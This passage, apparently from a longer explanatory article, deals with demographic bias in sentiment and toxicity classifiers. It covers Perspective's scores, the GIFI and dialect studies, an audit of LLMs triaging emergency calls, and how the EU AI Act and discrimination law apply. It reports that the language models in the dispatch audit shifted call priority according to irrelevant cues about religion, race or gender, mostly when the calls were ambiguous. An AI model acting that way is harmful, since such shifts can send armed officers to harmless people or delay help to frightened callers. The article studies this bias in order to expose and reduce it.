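| Wrong research finding | Party differences in the scores of the Polish classifier | That a published comparison of parties is wrong |

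AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as “toxic”* reports scores from Perspective, a Google subsidiary's service that estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic. Perspective gave "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a 32% probability of being toxic, and gave the same sentence with "French man" 3%. A website that hid every comment scoring above 30% would hide the first and publish the second, though the example doesn't show that any website used that cut-off. The two versions differ in gender as well as in race or nationality, so the pair doesn't show which word raised the score.

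The missing evidence does not mean these harms are rare. A customer who never gets a call back seldom learns that a classifier scored the complaint, and a company has little reason to publish a list of the messages it ignored.

### When the biased tool is the measuring instrument

Researchers who use sentiment scores to compare how people write about different groups measure two things at once:

measured difference = real difference in tone + difference caused by the tool

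For example, researchers who used the Polish classifier to compare coverage of two parties could mistake its bias for the attitude of the press. Changes in the mix of neutral texts can also make public mood appear to change when it hasn't.

The same problem affects tests of language models, because many use a sentiment classifier to judge the model's output. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) gives models prompts that differ only in a pronoun and compares the sentiment of their answers. In one example, the answer was rated positive with "he" or "she" but negative with a neopronoun, a newer alternative such as "xe". The model may have written something less friendly, but neopronouns are rare and classifiers sometimes give lower scores to text with unfamiliar words, so part of the gap may come from the classifier.

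Readers can see some of the differences in that study without a classifier. One model described "he" as assertive and critical and "she" as warm and deep. For less obvious cases, a researcher can take a finished answer, change only the pronoun and score it again. If the original answers differ by 0.10 and changing only the pronoun produces a difference of 0.04, about 0.06 comes from the model's wording. This is approximate, because the classifier may react to a pronoun more strongly in some sentences than in others.

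Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, also rely on an automatic classifier, which rates regard, or how favourably a text portrays the people in it. They collected more than 24,000 answers from two language models and found that requests written in African American or Singaporean English got more negative content than requests in standard English. Each request appeared in every version, so classifier bias against a particular topic would have affected all versions alike. But errors in scoring dialect would affect the versions differently if the models sometimes answered in the user's dialect.

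A sentiment tool can also miss a real difference. The résumé experiment that found gaps below 0.01 used VADER, a word list, to score the summaries. An applicant's name can't lower the score if the list contains no names, which is an advantage here. But if a model described one applicant as "brilliant" and another as "punctual", VADER would register a difference only if its list gave the two words different values.

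### Emergency calls with no clear sign of threat

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, invented transcripts of emergency calls. The models assigned each call one of five priority levels, from 1 (no police response) to 5 (an immediate specialised response). This task resembles sentiment classification because the model labels a short text that may contain an irrelevant cue about a person.

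The researchers wrote 15 pairs of calls in English and Mandarin. In five pairs, one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name and the other did not. In another five, one version described a suspect as a Black man and the other gave no description. The last five changed a person's gender. Each model received each version 30 times with different opening and closing phrases, which produced 19,800 answers. The researchers instructed the models to consider only what had happened and whether there was a suspect or an immediate danger.

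Six of the pairs described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation. In these pairs, the cue changed the average priority by 0.015 levels, ignoring direction. In the other nine, which included an abandoned bag and a stolen bicycle, the average change was 0.207 levels. All 34 cases in which a model's average moved by half a level or more came from these nine.

| Call | Cue | Change in English | Change in Mandarin |
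|---|---|---|---|
| A man leaves a backpack at a subway station | Muslim appearance or name | +0.385 | +0.227 |
| A man with a backpack stands near a monument | Muslim appearance or name | −0.233 | −0.261 |
| Someone follows the caller home at night | Female caller instead of male | +0.267 | +0.368 |
| A man follows the caller home at night | Suspect described as Black | −0.220 | −0.110 |
| A drunk man harasses people outside a bar | Suspect described as Black | +0.116 | +0.062 |

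The Mandarin results for the two calls about a Black suspect could be due to chance. The others are statistically significant.

A simple classifier would show the same contrast between clear and unclear calls. Suppose a name has a weight of −0.8. If the rest of the text adds up to 0, the name lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.31. If the rest adds up to 4, it lowers the probability only from 0.98 to 0.96. Language models don't add up word weights, but an irrelevant cue can still affect their output more when the relevant evidence is weak.

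The models didn't always treat the stereotyped group as more dangerous. The Muslim cue raised the priority of the abandoned bag but lowered that of the man near the monument, mostly because of a few models. Claude lowered the man's priority by 1.667 levels in English. Guey and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected some responses, but their data can't test this. Shifts in either direction can hurt someone, by bringing armed officers to a harmless man or leaving a frightened caller waiting.

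The study has no correct answers for the unclear calls, so it can't count wrong decisions. A description of a suspect might also give police useful information, so a call without one is an imperfect comparison. Adding a version that described the suspect as a white man would improve the comparison. The results measure how the models responded to calls written for the experiment, not how any dispatch centre performs.

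### Text-only sentiment analysis under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for emotion recognition systems, which it defines as systems that infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data is data about physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face, a voice or a way of moving, so a program that reads only words seems to fall outside the definition.

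The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* support this reading. They give sentiment analysis of a written article as an example that does not use biometric data, whereas inferring emotions from how a person types does, because keystroke rhythm is a behavioural characteristic.

| System | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scores the tone of a written article | Not emotion recognition |
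| Infers customers' anger from their voices | High-risk, but not banned |
| Infers employees' anger from their voices | Banned, with exceptions for medical and safety uses |

The example in the guidelines concerns the tone of an article, not the mood of its writer. A program that reads employees' emails to find out who is unhappy is a less clear case, although it also uses only words. The same reasoning suggests that the definition excludes a program that reads the transcript of a phone call but includes one that also analyses pitch or volume. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and a court could disagree.

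A text classifier can still be high-risk because of its purpose. The Act lists the high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads the list. Several entries could cover sentiment scores:

- **Managing workers.** The list includes systems that monitor or evaluate workers. The draft counts feedback scores that feed into employee files, so a program that turns customers' comments into a rating for each employee would probably qualify.
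- **Public benefits.** Systems that help authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits are high-risk. That could include a program that scores the tone of claimants' letters, if the score affects the decision.
- **Emergency calls.** The draft names programs that use language processing to judge the urgency of calls, and a chatbot that assesses how severe a mental health crisis is.

A company can't avoid these rules by buying the sentiment classifier as a separate part. The European Commission would assess components that together influence a decision about a person as one system. Having a human approve each decision doesn't remove the system from the list either. Some systems that only prepare material or perform a narrow procedural task are exempt, unless they profile people.

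But the list is exhaustive, and it has no general entry for shops' complaints queues or for moderating social media posts, so the two example cut-offs above would usually fall outside the high-risk rules.

### What applies in December 2026

Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, whose text appears in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for the listed uses, including the three above, will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education already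 applies, but it does not cover text-only analysis if the Commission's reading is right.

The amendments also make some audits easier. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. To test whether a classifier misreads complaints from members of an ethnic group, an auditor has to know who belongs to it, which is sensitive information under EU data protection law.

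Discrimination law applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Directive 2000/43/EC prohibits discrimination by race or ethnic origin at work and in services offered to the public. Directive 2000/78/EC covers religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only at work. Both cover direct discrimination, in which someone is treated worse because of such a characteristic, and indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification.

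Suppose an employer bases bonuses on the sentiment of customers' comments, and the same comment scores lower when it names Mehmet instead of Thomas. Mehmet might have a claim for ethnic discrimination even if the employer did not intend the difference. Once he presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. A test with swapped names could supply such facts, but he would first have to learn that the score existed and get access to the classifier. It is uncertain whether a court would act on a score shift of 0.03.

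Customers have less legal protection than workers. If a shop's classifier delays complaints that mention being gay, old or deaf, Directive 2000/78/EC does not apply, because the case is not about work. National laws often go further. Data protection law may also apply, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* makes the general point that a system the Act does not ban can still be unlawful under other rules.

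### What vendors tell their customers

In 2017, Google's page for the service suggested using it to "understand sentiment about your product on social media" and to analyse conversations in call centres, as Mashable reported. In both uses, a low score for an identity term could affect people. Because Google refused to describe the training data, customers had to discover such errors themselves.

Hugging Face is more open about the bias in its DistilBERT model. The model's page includes the example of the films shot in France and Afghanistan, yet developers have downloaded it millions of times. Some may have had harmless uses for it, but others may never have read the page, so disclosure alone is weak protection against harm.

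Vendors may also be unable to disclose errors because they haven't run the tests that would reveal them. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for its sentiment service. The team already tested its model extensively, but the researchers' method helped it test negation and other abilities more systematically. The team also proposed new tests, such as whether the model handles single sentences and whole paragraphs equally well, and said it would add the method to its development process.

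### Whether the use matters more than the score

One view is that a biased score is harmless until someone acts on it, so regulators and auditors should focus on how scores are used. A classifier that does no damage in a study of film reviews might do serious damage in a system that rates employees. The AI Act largely takes this view, classifying text systems by their intended purpose. The dispatch audit also supports it, because the same models treated groups almost identically in clear calls but differently in unclear ones. Guey and colleagues conclude that police and emergency agencies should test a model on their own kinds of calls before buying it.

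Critics can reply that a general service has thousands of uses, and its vendor can't foresee them all. A bias in the score reaches every customer at once, including small companies that have no one to run an audit, so correcting it at the source helps them all. A demeaning score also does harm as soon as a user sees it, even if no one bases a decision on it.

The harm a biased score does depends on how it is used. A difference of 0.03 in sentiment score may not matter when a person reads every complaint, but it can when a program discards complaints on the wrong side of a cut-off. That dependence is a less convincing reason to leave the score uncorrected, because most buyers can't see the training data or retrain the model. A company could test for bias by swapping the names in a few hundred old complaints and checking whether their places in the queue change. It could then move the cut-off,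 send borderline cases to staff or change supplier, but only the vendor could repair the classifier.

Even vendors may find it hard to avoid this bias. The computer scientist Ernest Davis told Motherboard that getting around it is easy "for each individual problem" but very difficult to do systematically. Google's later results fit his description, since the scores for "gay" and "straight" had been corrected but those for "hearing loss" were low.
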